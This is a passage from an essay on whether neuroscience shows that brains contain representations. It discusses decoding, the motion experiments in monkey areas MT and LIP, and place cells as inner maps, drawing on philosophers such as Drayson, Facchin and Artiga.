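Even when the brain does use the information, a decoder may not reveal the form in which the brain encodes it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded numbers in binary notation from features of their decimal notation. The two notations are different but systematically related. For instance, the last binary digit is 1 exactly when the last decimal digit is odd. A researcher who described numbers in decimal could therefore succeed in decoding a brain that worked in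 binary, and wrongly conclude that it worked in decimal. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, go further and deny that pattern analysis shows which patterns of activity represent a category.

Evidence that the brain uses the information decoded from it has to come from other methods. For faces, some evidence comes from electrical stimulation. Allison, Ginter and colleagues found, in *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, that stimulating face-responsive sites often left patients briefly unable to name familiar faces. Krakauer and Ramsey would object that a causal role alone doesn't make something a representation. Haxby's study shows that the weak responses outside the face area carry information about faces, but it gives no evidence that anybody needs them to recognise a face.

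### Whether a linear decoder models a reader

Some researchers try to narrow the gap between what a decoder can extract and what the brain uses by allowing only linear decoders, which take a weighted sum of the recorded activity. To a first approximation, a neuron does the same with the signals it receives from other neurons. If a linear decoder can distinguish faces from houses, a single neuron further along could do so too. The decoder would then measure the information in the activity and also model a plausible way for the brain to use it.

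This is a reasonable argument that the brain could use the information, but it doesn't show that any neuron has the right connections. In Haxby's study, the relevant voxels occupied about 23 cubic centimetres of cortex on average, and a cell that read the whole pattern would need inputs from all over that volume. Ritchie and colleagues' objection therefore applies to linear decoders too.

Pohl and colleagues doubt the restriction for the opposite reason, that it may exclude codes the brain does use. They accept that simple codes are useful because they are easy to read, and that evolution may have favoured them for important features. But a single neuron already computes a nonlinear function of its inputs, and many layers of neurons can approximate functions of any complexity. They conclude that researchers must find out by experiment how complex the brain's codes are. This seems right, but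 without the restriction, a successful decoder is even weaker evidence that the brain could read the information in practice.

A correct model of the reader would provide a standard of error as well as a measure of information. Pohl and colleagues call this model g. It takes a neural response and gives the feature value that later processing reads from it. Suppose a line tilts 30 degrees to the right and a viewer reports 25 degrees. If g(r) is 25 degrees, the response misrepresented the line, but if g(r) is 30 degrees, the response was correct and the error came later. Sensitivity can't distinguish these cases, because a response that was always five degrees out would still have perfect sensitivity, as with the prism glasses.

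Finding g would show how later processing treats the response, but it would leave open the philosophical question of why that treatment concerns the tilt of the line in the world and not, for instance, the pattern of light on the retina. Pohl and colleagues say they did not design their framework to settle what a representation is.

Artificial neural networks allow a more thorough test, because researchers can record every unit and alter any of them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two shapes and two faces, where the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious method is to judge each pair separately and then compare the judgements. To test whether a trained network works this way, researchers look for a state that carries information about whether the faces match, set it to the value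 it would have for mismatched faces, and see whether the network's answer changes accordingly. If it does, the network uses the information, and setting the state incorrectly produces a recognisable mistake. In one such network, no group of units played this role by itself, but researchers found a state that did after rotating the axes along which they described a layer's activity, which is a linear operation. Linearity matters because Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if arbitrarily complicated mappings are allowed, then under minimal conditions a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the better mappings are those that help to predict what the network will do with new inputs. Researchers therefore still have to choose among decoders, even when they have complete access to a system.

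### Brette's criticism of the coding metaphor

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks the trouble begins with the idea of a neural code, which he argues is often misleading. The idea is usually that the senses convert properties of the world into a message made of spikes, and the rest of the brain reads it.

One of his reasons is that what a response "encodes" depends on conditions that the response doesn't indicate. In a modified version of the earlier example, a neuron fires 5 spikes for a dim house, 10 for a bright house or a dim face, and 15 for a bright face. Ten spikes would reliably indicate a house in an experiment with only bright pictures, but a face in one with only dim pictures. Either experimenter could report a perfect code for faces, but sensitivity falls to 0.5 when the lighting varies, and the brain has to deal with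 both kinds of lighting.

This objection is strong against conclusions drawn from single neurons in narrow experiments, but weaker against conclusions about whole populations. Pohl and colleagues cite work on the primary visual cortex in which the firing of individual neurons changed with a pattern's contrast, but researchers could decode the pattern's orientation from the population regardless of contrast. Researchers can measure this kind of invariance to find out how far Brette's worry applies in a given case.

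Brette also argues that a code carries information only for someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. Haxby's group could match patterns to categories because they knew which blocks had contained chairs, but the brain has no such list. Brette thinks a perceptual system must instead build its knowledge from the relations between its sensory signals and the animal's actions. A defender of coding can answer that later stages could learn what to do with a response from its consequences, as Ewert's toads learned to snap at a moving hand. That answer relies on how the animal uses the response, so it supports the use reading of representation and not the inference from decoding alone.

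His remaining objection concerns time. A spike is an event that affects other neurons at a particular moment, and those neurons may soon affect the one that fired. Variables such as an average firing rate are the experimenter's descriptions of many such events. Haxby's study averaged each half of the data for a category over six 24-second blocks, or nearly two and a half minutes of viewing. A person recognises a chair in well under a second, so no part of the brain could have used that average to recognise one.

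Brette concludes that the coding metaphor can't be the basis for a theory of how the brain works. The objection about time doesn't quite establish this, because an average may summarise many brief responses that each had the effect in question. Whether they did is a causal question. Although Pohl and colleagues speak freely of neural codes, they cite Brette in support of testing functionality causally.

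## Motion perception in monkeys: whether the brain uses the signal

Haxby's group recorded activity without interfering with it, so their results leave open whether the rest of the brain uses the information. Neuroscientists studying how monkeys judge motion have gone further by exciting and silencing the neurons that respond to motion and measuring how the monkeys' judgements change.

### Moving dots and the middle temporal area

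In the usual task, a monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while dots flicker in a patch of the screen. Each time the computer redraws a dot, it either shifts the dot in one direction, such as rightward, or puts it somewhere at random. The coherence of the motion is the probability that the computer shifts the dot. At 51.2 per cent the direction is obvious, and at 3.2 per cent it is hard to see. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets and gets juice for a correct answer. At zero coherence neither answer is correct, so the computer picks one at random to reward.

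Almost all the neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), part of the visual cortex, respond to movement. Each fires most for motion in one direction, and neurons that prefer similar directions lie together in columns, so a single electrode can excite many of them at once. *Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018) describes two early interventions on this area. William Newsome and Edmond Paré reported in 1988 that chemically inactivating MT made monkeys much worse at judging motion but no worse at other visual tasks. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and Newsome passed a weak current through groups of MT neurons, and the monkeys' choices shifted towards the direction those neurons preferred.

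Silencing MT can have a very large effect. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) injected MT with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, in six sessions with two monkeys. The monkeys' sensitivity to direction, measured by how steeply their choices changed with the strength of the motion, fell by 68.5 per cent. In three of the sessions, the researchers also moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover. The monkeys then performed normally, so the drug had not simply made them drowsy.

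Silencing MT shows that the monkeys need something there, and stimulating it shows that the neurons' preferred directions matter. Stimulation pushes choices towards the preferred direction of whichever neurons the electrode reaches, whereas a general disturbance would only make choices less accurate. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, found that stimulation also made monkeys quicker to choose the preferred direction and slower to choose the opposite one. They concluded that the rest of the brain treats the activity of these neurons as evidence for one direction and against the other.

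### Evidence that builds up in the parietal cortex

To answer, the monkey has to turn what it sees into an eye movement. *Motion perception* (Shadlen and Newsome, 1996) described early recordings during the motion task from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. Many LIP neurons fire when a monkey intends to look at a particular place. If one of the targets is in that place, the neuron's firing rises while the monkey watches motion that favours that target and falls when the motion favours the other one. Stronger motion makes the firing change faster. When monkeys can answer as soon as they are ready, the firing reaches about the same level just before the eyes move, however strong the motion was.

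Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, explain this pattern with a model in which the brain adds up evidence until it has enough. If v is the evidence so far, then over a short time Δt it changes as follows:

v(t + Δt) = v(t) + kCΔt + noise

Here C is the coherence, positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward, and k is a constant. The monkey looks right when v reaches an upper bound and left when it reaches a lower one. In this model, MT supplies the evidence at each moment and LIP keeps the running total.

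To find out whether LIP influences the decision or only reflects it, Hanks and colleagues stimulated 24 sites in LIP in two monkeys. One target was in the place the stimulated neurons responded to, and the dots were elsewhere. With the current on, the monkeys chose that target slightly more often, an effect equivalent to shifting the coherence towards it by 2.1 percentage points in one monkey and 1.0 in the other. They also chose it faster and the other target more slowly. The current never moved the eyes by itself, and it didn't change how quickly the monkeys looked at a single target when they had nothing to decide.

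Hanks and colleagues then fitted the model to one monkey's data from both areas. Stimulating MT was equivalent to adding 9.3 percentage points to the coherence. Stimulating LIP hardly changed the effective coherence, but it gave v a head start of 16.9 per cent of the distance to the bound. If the two bounds are equally far away and there is no net motion, this head start raises the chance of choosing the favoured target from 50 to about 58 per cent. Extra coherence adds evidence for as long as the monkey watches, whereas a head start is added only once, which explains why MT stimulation shifted choices much more than LIP stimulation did, even at sites where the two had similar effects on reaction time. The difference also suggests that later processing treats the MT signal as evidence and the LIP signal as a total.

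### Silencing the parietal cortex

Katz and colleagues compared how well activity in each area predicted the monkeys' choices with how much the choices depended on that activity. They measured prediction by choice probability, which is calculated for each neuron from trials with identical motion. It is the chance that the neuron fired more on a random trial where the monkey made the choice that goes with higher firing than on a random trial where it made the other choice. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing does not predict the choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

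In 21 sessions with muscimol in LIP, the monkeys' sensitivity fell by only 3.7 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant, and they did not become biased towards either target. If a strong correlation with choice indicated a strong influence on it, silencing LIP should have impaired the monkeys more than silencing MT did. The drug was working, because in a separate task where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues suggest that the current in the earlier stimulation experiment may also have affected connected areas.

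Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find a temporary deficit. They trained two monkeys to judge moving dots and two to judge which of two targets had appeared first. They then silenced LIP in one hemisphere, over a volume about one and a half times as large as in the study by Katz and colleagues. In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. The bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. The monkeys' brains had compensated for the loss in the practised task but not in general. When two of the monkeys could pick a treat on either side at the end of the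 experiment, both still favoured the unaffected side.

Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of such a recovery and found none. Jeurissen's group suspect that the smaller injections spared enough neurons to weaken the effect and speed up the recovery. They also suggest that the earlier study's conspicuous moving patterns may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. The second explanation seems less likely to be the main one, because Katz and colleagues found no deficit with ordinary moving dots either.

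Monkeys can make up for losses in MT too. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that using light to silence small groups of MT neurons that preferred similar directions changed monkeys' choices and confidence. The effect weakened over tens of minutes, and it largely disappeared within a single trial if the stimulus and the suppression lasted more than 350 milliseconds.

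### Inferring use from correlation

Someone who had only the recordings would probably have concluded that the judgement depended more on LIP than on MT. That inference can fail because a choice that pools many noisy neurons will correlate only weakly with any one of them, even if it depends on them all. A strong correlation may also arise because the neuron receives signals from areas where the choice has already formed. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns that choice probabilities may come from such top-down signals.

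One way to separate the two sources is to silence the neurons around an electrode and measure choice probability again from the electrical signals that remain. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes this experiment in MT and, with a task about form, in the visual area V4. Any choice signal that survives the silencing can't depend on the local neurons' spikes.

Silencing experiments are also hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues propose that a neural state represents something only if removing the state blocks the behaviour that it enables. By that criterion, LIP would not represent the evidence for a choice if another area could take over its function within a few hundred trials. But the brain may still be using LIP when another area could replace it, just as a pilot uses the main altimeter even if the backup would be enough to land. As Jeurissen and colleagues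 write, "causation does not imply necessity". They add that a deficit doesn't prove that the silenced area performs the function, because silencing one area can disrupt another.

The evidence that the brain uses a signal is therefore strongest where different kinds of intervention agree. In MT, silencing makes judgements of motion worse, and stimulation biases them towards the direction that the neurons signal. This is good evidence of what Pohl and colleagues call functionality. LIP probably contributes to some decisions, but the monkeys need it much less than its close correlation with choice suggests.

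### Whether neuroscientists observe representations

Thomson and Piccinini think experiments of this kind should end the debate about whether neural representations exist. Philosophers usually treat representations as theoretical posits, things nobody has observed but that a theory needs in order to explain behaviour. Neurons once had a similar status. In the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether nerve fibres formed one continuous network or belonged to separate cells, until better stains and microscopes settled the question. Thomson and Piccinini argue that neuroscientists now observe and manipulate representations as routinely as they do neurons.

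Thomson and Piccinini hold that a sensory signal represents a state of affairs if the system that produces it has the function of producing signals that carry information about that state and can guide behaviour towards it. They derive three tests from this definition: the signal must carry information about something outside the system, similar signals must correspond systematically to similar states of the world, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. MT passes all three, because its neurons respond selectively to direction, neighbouring columns prefer similar directions, and interventions on the area change the monkeys' choices. Thomson and Piccinini limit their claim to neural representations of this modest kind and do not offer it as an account of thoughts about unicorns or numbers.

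In *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, a reply published in *Theoria*, Drayson (2025) objects that an electrode records a neuron's activity, and not all neural activity is representational. A researcher has to apply criteria from a theory of representation to conclude that the activity in MT represents motion. So Thomson and Piccinini have used observations and a theory to infer that representations exist, which is how scientists argue for theoretical posits.

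This isn't decisive on its own, because people can observe things that fall under a theoretical or functional concept. Someone who watches a heart at work sees a pump, though calling it a pump relies on knowing what pumps do. The problem for Thomson and Piccinini is that their definition requires a biological function, which their three tests leave out. Suppose the dots have no net motion and a current activates neurons tuned to rightward motion. Thomson and Piccinini's theory implies that the neurons misrepresent the dots, but on a theory that content is whatever causes the signal, they correctly represent "rightward motion or a current". The recordings and the monkey's choices would be the same on both theories, so the experiment doesn't show which content the signal has.

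Drayson also considers whether manipulation could show that representations are real where observation cannot. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that physicists can believe in electrons without accepting any particular theory of them, because physicists use electrons as tools. They spray electrons onto a metal ball to change its charge, and Hacking wrote that "if you can spray them, they are real". The philosopher Bence Nanay applies this argument to motor representations, but in his examples the experimenters change the position or size of an object and infer that a representation has changed. Drayson accepts that stimulating MT is a better parallel, because the experimenter acts directly on the neurons. But the experimenter changes a firing rate, and describing this as changing a representation requires a theory of how the firing rate gets its content.

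The requirement that similar signals correspond to similar states of the world is also disputed. Drayson doubts that a single neuron has enough internal structure to mirror anything. Thomson and Piccinini could answer that the whole area has this structure, since its columns form an orderly map of directions. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, concludes that nobody has observed structural representations in the brain.

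### Representation or causal mediator

Drayson allows that the experiments may support a theory that posits representations. But the objection in Krakauer and Ramsey's 2026 paper, which Sprevak and Fallon summarise, applies here. Causal mediators, which are states through which one thing affects another, could explain the same results. In the motion task, the dots make certain MT neurons fire, these neurons affect others, and the monkey looks to the right. A current that makes the same MT neurons fire has the same result.

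Even the match between stimulation and extra coherence fits this explanation. If the dots affect the choice mainly through MT, then anything that has the same effect on MT firing as more coherent dots should also have the same effect on the choice. This explanation doesn't require the firing to be about motion, which is why Krakauer and Ramsey ask how later computations use the state.

Rosa Cao also ties representation to use, but her account is easier for MT to satisfy. Her 2022 talk *What are representations for?* describes one notion on which a representation is anything that plays a particular role, such as carrying information for a user. In *Putting representations to use*, a paper from the same year that Drayson discusses, Cao holds that a neural state can serve as a representation to the degree that changing one of its physical properties produces a matching change in the content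 that behaviour reflects. MT does well by this standard, because the direction in which stimulation biases the monkey depends on which neurons the electrode excites. LIP does badly in the experiments by Katz and colleagues, despite its high choice probability. Cao is a pragmatist, so on her view what counts as a representation depends partly on the researcher's interests and methods of intervention.

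An experiment that would distinguish these views is surprisingly hard to find. Suppose a monkey learns to press a left-hand lever when dots move right. Cao's account suggests that stimulating MT neurons that prefer rightward motion should now make the monkey press the left lever more often, even if it was never stimulated while using the levers. But the mediator account predicts this too. During training, the dots affected the monkey through those neurons, so the training would have connected their firing to the left lever.

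The two accounts differ more over what to expect when the signal fails. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that later areas may detect that their usual source of information is compromised and switch to another. If so, the neurons that take over should be ones that carry similar information about the choice, wherever in the brain they are. There is reason to expect this if the brain uses LIP as a source of information, but the claim that LIP is a mediator gives no such reason by itself. Someone who makes only that claim could still explain the recovery afterwards as learning from lost rewards. No experiment has yet identified what takes over.

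The monkeys' training also gives a reason to mention information. Researchers rewarded choices that matched the motion, so the pathway from MT to the eyes came to work as it does partly because the firing in MT varied with the direction of the dots. This is Dretske's point about why a state has the effects it has, and it supports the claim that the brain uses the firing because of the information it carries. Krakauer and Ramsey can accept this and still deny that information of this kind amounts to content. Their objection succeeds in that respect, because the motion experiments give much stronger evidence that the brain uses the signal than that a neuron can be wrong.

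Some of the evidence they ask for may come from the stage that ends a decision. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when researchers inactivated the superior colliculus, a midbrain area with connections to and from LIP, monkeys behaved as if they needed more evidence before answering. They took longer, especially when the motion was weak, and the delay was too long to be explained by slower eye movements alone. Silencing LIP has not had this effect. The colliculus may therefore help compare the accumulated evidence with a bound, which would be a specific way of using it. Krakauer and Ramsey might still not be satisfied, since a cistern also stops filling when the water reaches a set level, and few people would say the water represents anything.

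Kenneth Aizawa, in another of the papers that Sprevak and Fallon introduce, argues that scientists can make the case for representations by inferring unseen states from behaviour, without starting from neurons whose activity varies with a stimulus. Monkeys judge motion more accurately when they have longer to watch it, which suggests that something in them accumulates evidence, whether or not it is in LIP. The failure to find a lasting deficit after silencing LIP is therefore less of a threat to the idea that monkeys accumulate evidence. But Aizawa's argument doesn't answer Krakauer and Ramsey, because a state inferred from behaviour could also be a causal mediator.

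## Place cells in the hippocampus: representation as an inner map

A neuron in MT fires when something moves in front of the monkey, so critics can describe it as one link in a causal chain from the dots to the eye movement. This description fits a map less well, because a map helps people reach places they cannot yet see. Philosophers who defend neural representation therefore often turn to the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobes. Some of its neurons fire when a rat is in a particular place, and the same neurons can fire in an orderly sequence when the rat is somewhere else.

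### From single cells to the rat's position

Psychologists spoke of inner maps before anyone had found place cells. *Neuroscientist Freyja Ólafsdóttir on the hippocampus, place cells, and the cognitive map* describes a maze experiment in which many rats reached their reward by a corridor they had never taken. The psychologist Edward Tolman concluded that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze.

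John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky suspected that this map was in the hippocampus, because rats with damage there do badly in mazes and ignore drastic changes in their surroundings. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (1971), they reported preliminary recordings from freely moving rats. They implanted electrodes in 23 rats, according to the magazine The Psychologist. *The human hippocampus beyond the cognitive map* says they recorded from 76 units and concentrated on eight, the first "place cells".

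Even these eight did not respond to place alone. One stopped firing when the lights went out, while others kept firing in the dark, perhaps driven by other senses or by memory. Four of the eight fired only when the rat was moderately alert, in the right part of the platform and receiving a suitable stimulus, such as being firmly held.

Later work strengthened the case. Pohl and colleagues report that a place cell's response to location does not depend on any particular sight, smell or sound. Some cells track the rat's position relative to a landmark or a reward, and others track its position in the room. In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton showed that they could infer the rat's position, at every location they investigated, from the combined activity of many hippocampal cells. One cell would not be enough, because when it is not firing, researchers can tell only that the rat is outside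 that cell's place.

Successfully decoding a rat's position from hippocampal activity doesn't show that the hippocampus contains a map. A researcher could infer the position just as well from a list that paired each pattern of activity with a place, even if the patterns didn't reflect how the places were arranged.

### Activity for places the animal is not in

Suppose four place cells, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, fire one after another as a rat runs along a track. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes evidence that such cells also fire in the same order before the rat sets off (forward preplay) and in the order *d*, *c*, *b*, *a* after the run (reverse replay). During preplay the rat is still at the start of the track, so *d* cannot be firing because the rat is at *d*'s place.

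Reverse replay might be only an after-effect of the run, but preplay looks more like planning. Nicholas Shea has suggested that preplay could help the rat take the shortest route, if its brain runs through the sequences for several routes and favours the shortest sequence. Artiga adopts this as a supposition, and it needs more evidence. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto have questioned whether the brain really uses these sequences as stand-ins for the available routes. A sequence could match a route perfectly without affecting which way the rat goes.

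Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway whose stimulation is rewarding, when a place cell fired spontaneously in sleeping animals. After waking, the animals were more likely to visit that cell's place. The natural explanation is that the cell's firing was still connected with the place while the animal slept elsewhere, so rewarding the firing made the place attractive. But Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) point out in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* that the stimulation probably also rewarded neurons in other parts of the brain that were active at the same time. The result therefore does not show what the place cell did by itself.

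### Making mice act as if they were elsewhere

Robinson and colleagues activated place cells directly. They trained mice, with their heads held still, to run along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in an unmarked reward zone and lick at least three times there. Licking more than ten times elsewhere, or running into the wall at the end of the track, ended the trial. Before any stimulation, the mice succeeded on 61 per cent of trials.

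The neurons carried one protein that glowed when they were active and another that made them fire when a laser struck them. In an average session, the researchers recorded from about 605 neurons, of which 141 had a preferred place on the track. They then picked out cells that preferred the reward zone, cells that preferred the start of the track, or cells with no preferred place. As the mouse crossed the middle of the track, they activated one of these groups for a second.

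Activating reward-zone cells made the mice lick more in the middle of the track, where there was no reward (*p* = 0.0098, 12 sessions with 8 mice). On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded. Activating start cells didn't increase licking, and neither did activating cells with no preferred place, even though more neurons responded. General excitement of the hippocampus therefore doesn't explain the effect. Activating start cells made the mice run past the reward zone more often than activating reward-zone cells did (*p* = 0.018), as if they thought they had further to go.

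Another explanation is that the cells stand for actions. Mice normally lick and slow down in the reward zone, and run fast without licking near the start, so each group of cells might promote the behaviour that usually goes with it. The overshooting counts somewhat against this, because it happened after the stimulation had ended. But even if the cells do stand for places, the experiment is like moving the "you are here" marker on a map. It shows that the mouse's behaviour depends on the marker, but leaves open whether the mouse uses the layout of the rest of the map.

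Another result comes closer to testing the layout. After the stimulation, many cells' preferred places had shifted towards the middle of the track. Licking in the reward zone declined more in sessions where the peak of the distribution of preferred places had moved further from that zone. This relationship was weak, accounting for about 12 per cent of the variation across 41 sessions (*p* = 0.026). It also does not distinguish a change in the relations among cells from a change in what each cell responds to.

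### The conditions for a structural representation

Facchin uses a widely accepted definition by the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski to say when something inside an animal works like a map. A vehicle is a structural representation of a target if:

- the vehicle is structurally similar to the target;
- this similarity guides the system's actions towards the target;
- it can do so even when the target is not affecting the vehicle;
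- the system can detect the vehicle's errors.

Structural similarity has a precise meaning. Parts of the vehicle, v₁, v₂ and so on, must correspond one-to-one to parts of the target, t₁, t₂ and so on. There must also be one relation R among the parts of the vehicle and one relation G among the parts of the target, such that

R(v₁, v₂) → G(t₁, t₂)

and likewise for every other pair. On a road map, if one dot is to the left of another, the first town is west of the second. A map that showed some distances by spacing and others by colour would fail, because R has to be the same relation throughout.

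For place cells, the tendency of one cell to activate another is a better candidate for R than closeness in the tissue, since cells that prefer nearby places tend to activate each other. Closeness doesn't work because, as Artiga notes, neighbouring place cells are no more likely to prefer nearby places than any two cells chosen at random, except perhaps within small clusters. If there is a map in the hippocampus, it consists in how the cells activate each other, not in where they are.

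Unlike place cells, cells in the primary visual cortex are laid out like the visual field, but this layout may only save energy by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If so, moving the cells while preserving their connections would not change what the animal sees.

The evidence that the similarity guides action is incomplete. Artiga proposes testing this by changing the correspondence between the two relations, since weakening it should make the animal less successful and strengthening it more successful. Nobody has shown this clearly for place cells. Preplay and the sleep experiment provide better evidence that the vehicle can work in the target's absence, although preplay fully meets this condition only if it affects the rat's choice.

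A rat's map can be wrong if, for example, the rat learned it in one maze and is now using it to find its way through another. The rat then takes wrong turns. Facchin thinks that in a brain the ability to detect such errors follows from the map's role in guiding action, because failure is then a sign that the map is wrong. Place cells do change their firing when the surroundings change. We would expect this if the rat corrected its map, but new sensory input could also produce the change without any detection of error.

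### Why a map seems to meet Ramsey's challenge

Ramsey asked what an inner state does that makes it function as a representation, given that nobody inside the head reads it. Shea's suggestion about preplay provides an answer, because a mechanism that favours short sequences does not need to understand maps. If the tendencies among the cells did not match the layout of the maze, the mechanism would work in the same way but choose badly. The match therefore explains the rat's success, just as the accuracy of a road map explains a driver's success.

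Artiga doubts that the use of structure is what makes this a clear case of representation. Some crickets have cells that detect the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose one such cell fires fifty times faster when it is "on" than when it is "off". The relation between these two states corresponds to a relation between ultrasound and ordinary noise, so on a loose definition the cell is a structural representation. But the cricket uses only the two states, not the relation between them. If a drug made the cell fire a hundred times faster instead of fifty, the cricket would escape just as well, provided that "on" still coincided with ultrasound.

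Requiring an animal to use the relation excludes the cricket's cell but includes simple kinds of learning. A bee can learn to associate yellow with nectar. This helps the bee because the connection between two of its inner states matches a real connection between colour and food. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there learn the wrong association and do badly once the paint has gone. Yet the mechanism behind this learning may be little more than two connected detectors.

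Place cells would satisfy much stricter definitions of representation. Shea suggests that some part of the brain responds to the relation itself by comparing sequences, and can do so when the rat is not on the route. Artiga worries that these extra features, especially use in the target's absence, may be what makes the cells look representational. The cricket also has structural similarity, but few people find it impressive there. Artiga's worry is a good objection to defining representation by structure alone, but not a reason to deny that place cells represent. It makes the evidence about preplay more important, because without that evidence the hippocampus loses the feature that most clearly separates it from a set of detectors.

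### Facchin's case that nobody has observed such a map

Facchin argues that nobody has observed a structural representation in neural activity at any scale. Like Drayson, he finds no suitable parts in a single neuron's response. No neuroscientist claims, for example, that the first spike in a series represents the left-hand end of a bar.

Maps laid out in the tissue have parts, but Facchin argues that the brain doesn't use their layout. In a 2016 experiment, Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to the area of rats' cortex that responds to touch on the body. The connections followed the body map there in some rats but not in others. Rats with matching connections learned to use the sensors faster, but the others eventually did equally well. Facchin acknowledges that the experiment does not isolate the effect of layout, because it changed which sensors fed which neurons as well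 as the spatial match.

Facchin accepts that place cells are different, because their tendency to activate each other does affect behaviour. But he objects that they do not correspond one-to-one to places, since they also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. A map can merge Rome and Paris into one dot and still be a map if it gets other cities right, but Facchin thinks that something is no longer a map if every dot stands for several things.

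Suppose that cell *a* responds both to a corner of the room and to the smell of banana, and cell *b* responds to the door. The tendency of *a* to activate *b* might represent that the corner is near the door, but the similarity between the cells' activity and the room gives no more reason to accept this reading than to accept that the banana is near the door. If the tendency represents both, it is false whenever the banana is elsewhere, even if the rat finds the door easily, so accurate representation no longer matches successful behaviour. If it represents that one or the other is near the door, the disjunction problem returns.

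The map might be the full range of patterns that the hippocampus can produce, with similar patterns corresponding to similar situations. Facchin objects that the parts of a physical thing must exist at the same time, whereas a brain region can produce only one pattern at a time. He notes that this objection also rules out inner simulations, and it would seem to rule out preplay sequences too.

Facchin draws a dilemma from this for philosophers such as Piccinini, who hold that neuroscience explains an ability by describing the physical parts that produce it. If representations are among those parts, their content has to make a causal difference. The content of an arbitrary symbol doesn't seem to, because the symbol's physical properties would have the same effects whatever it meant. In a structural representation, the relations that fix the content also produce the effects. If there are no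 structural representations, Facchin argues, these philosophers must either remove representation from their explanations or treat talk of inner maps as a convenient description, as Egan does. The first option would mean reinterpreting a huge amount of data, and the second would mean giving up the claim that the maps are real parts of the mechanism.

### How defenders can answer

The philosopher Jonny Lee objected to Facchin that neural maps may be messier than textbook examples. Defenders of structural representation generally hold that a map needs to match its target only as well as the task requires. Facchin answers that this allows for occasional mismatches but not for a mismatch in nearly every cell. That reply is fair if each cell has to stand for one thing in all circumstances. But a cell's response to banana matters only if it interferes with navigation, and other cells may compensate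 for it.

The brain might also separate place from smell across a population of cells, much as orientation was separated from contrast in the visual cortex work that Pohl and colleagues cite. Each part of the map would then be a pattern across many cells, and Facchin could again object that these patterns do not occur together.

The objection that the patterns do not occur together is less convincing. The parts of a spoken sentence do not occur together either, yet the sentence carries content. The tendency of one pattern to lead to another also depends on connections that all exist at once. Facchin argues that each of these connections helps store many contents, so the connections cannot correspond one-to-one to anything. But the patterns, not the connections, have to correspond to places. Shea allows for this by defining a structural representation as a collection of representations whose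 relations represent relations among their targets. Facchin rejects the definition because a collection is abstract and cannot be part of a mechanism. But the network of cells that produces the patterns is concrete, and a defender can say that this network is the part of the mechanism.

The task a rat is performing can also help determine what its place cells represent. Structural similarity alone is not enough, since the relations among the cells probably match the layout of many things besides the rat's maze. Defenders can use similarity to explain how the neural state works as a map, and biological function or the task to determine what it is a map of. When the rat is finding its way to the door, the relevant correspondence is with the corner rather than the banana. Facchin objects that neurons have many changing functions, and that an animal's present surroundings cannot determine the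 content when it is using the map to plan. But planning a route is still a task about places, wherever the rat is at the time.

Hutto would say that all this describes a useful similarity, not content. Defenders reply that the map is accurate when its match with the surroundings brings success and inaccurate when a mismatch brings failure, and that this difference explains the rat's behaviour. The explanation is the same whatever word we use for this difference, so part of the dispute is about wording, as it was with the frog.

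The dilemma therefore depends on a stricter definition than neuroscientists need to accept, but Facchin is right that the crucial observation is missing. To make it, researchers would have to change the order in which place cells activate each other without changing each cell's preferred place, and then test whether the animal planned worse routes. Robinson's group showed that activating a few cells can mislead a mouse about what to do next, but not that the mouse uses the relations among the cells to find its way.

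## A governor, a fielder and an infant: explaining behaviour by dynamics

Nobody has yet shown that a rat finds its way by using the relations among its place cells, which raises the question of how much behaviour we can explain without inner maps or other representations. A dynamical explanation uses equations to describe how a system's state changes over time. Newton explained the orbit of Mars this way, without supposing that Mars represents the sun. Since the 1990s, some philosophers and psychologists have hoped to explain behaviour similarly, by treating an animal and its surroundings as one changing system.

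The hope of explaining behaviour by dynamics seems most reasonable when an animal acts on something it is in contact with. It is harder to sustain when a fielder runs towards a place the ball has not reached, or when an infant reaches for a toy that is out of sight.

### Van Gelder's steam engine

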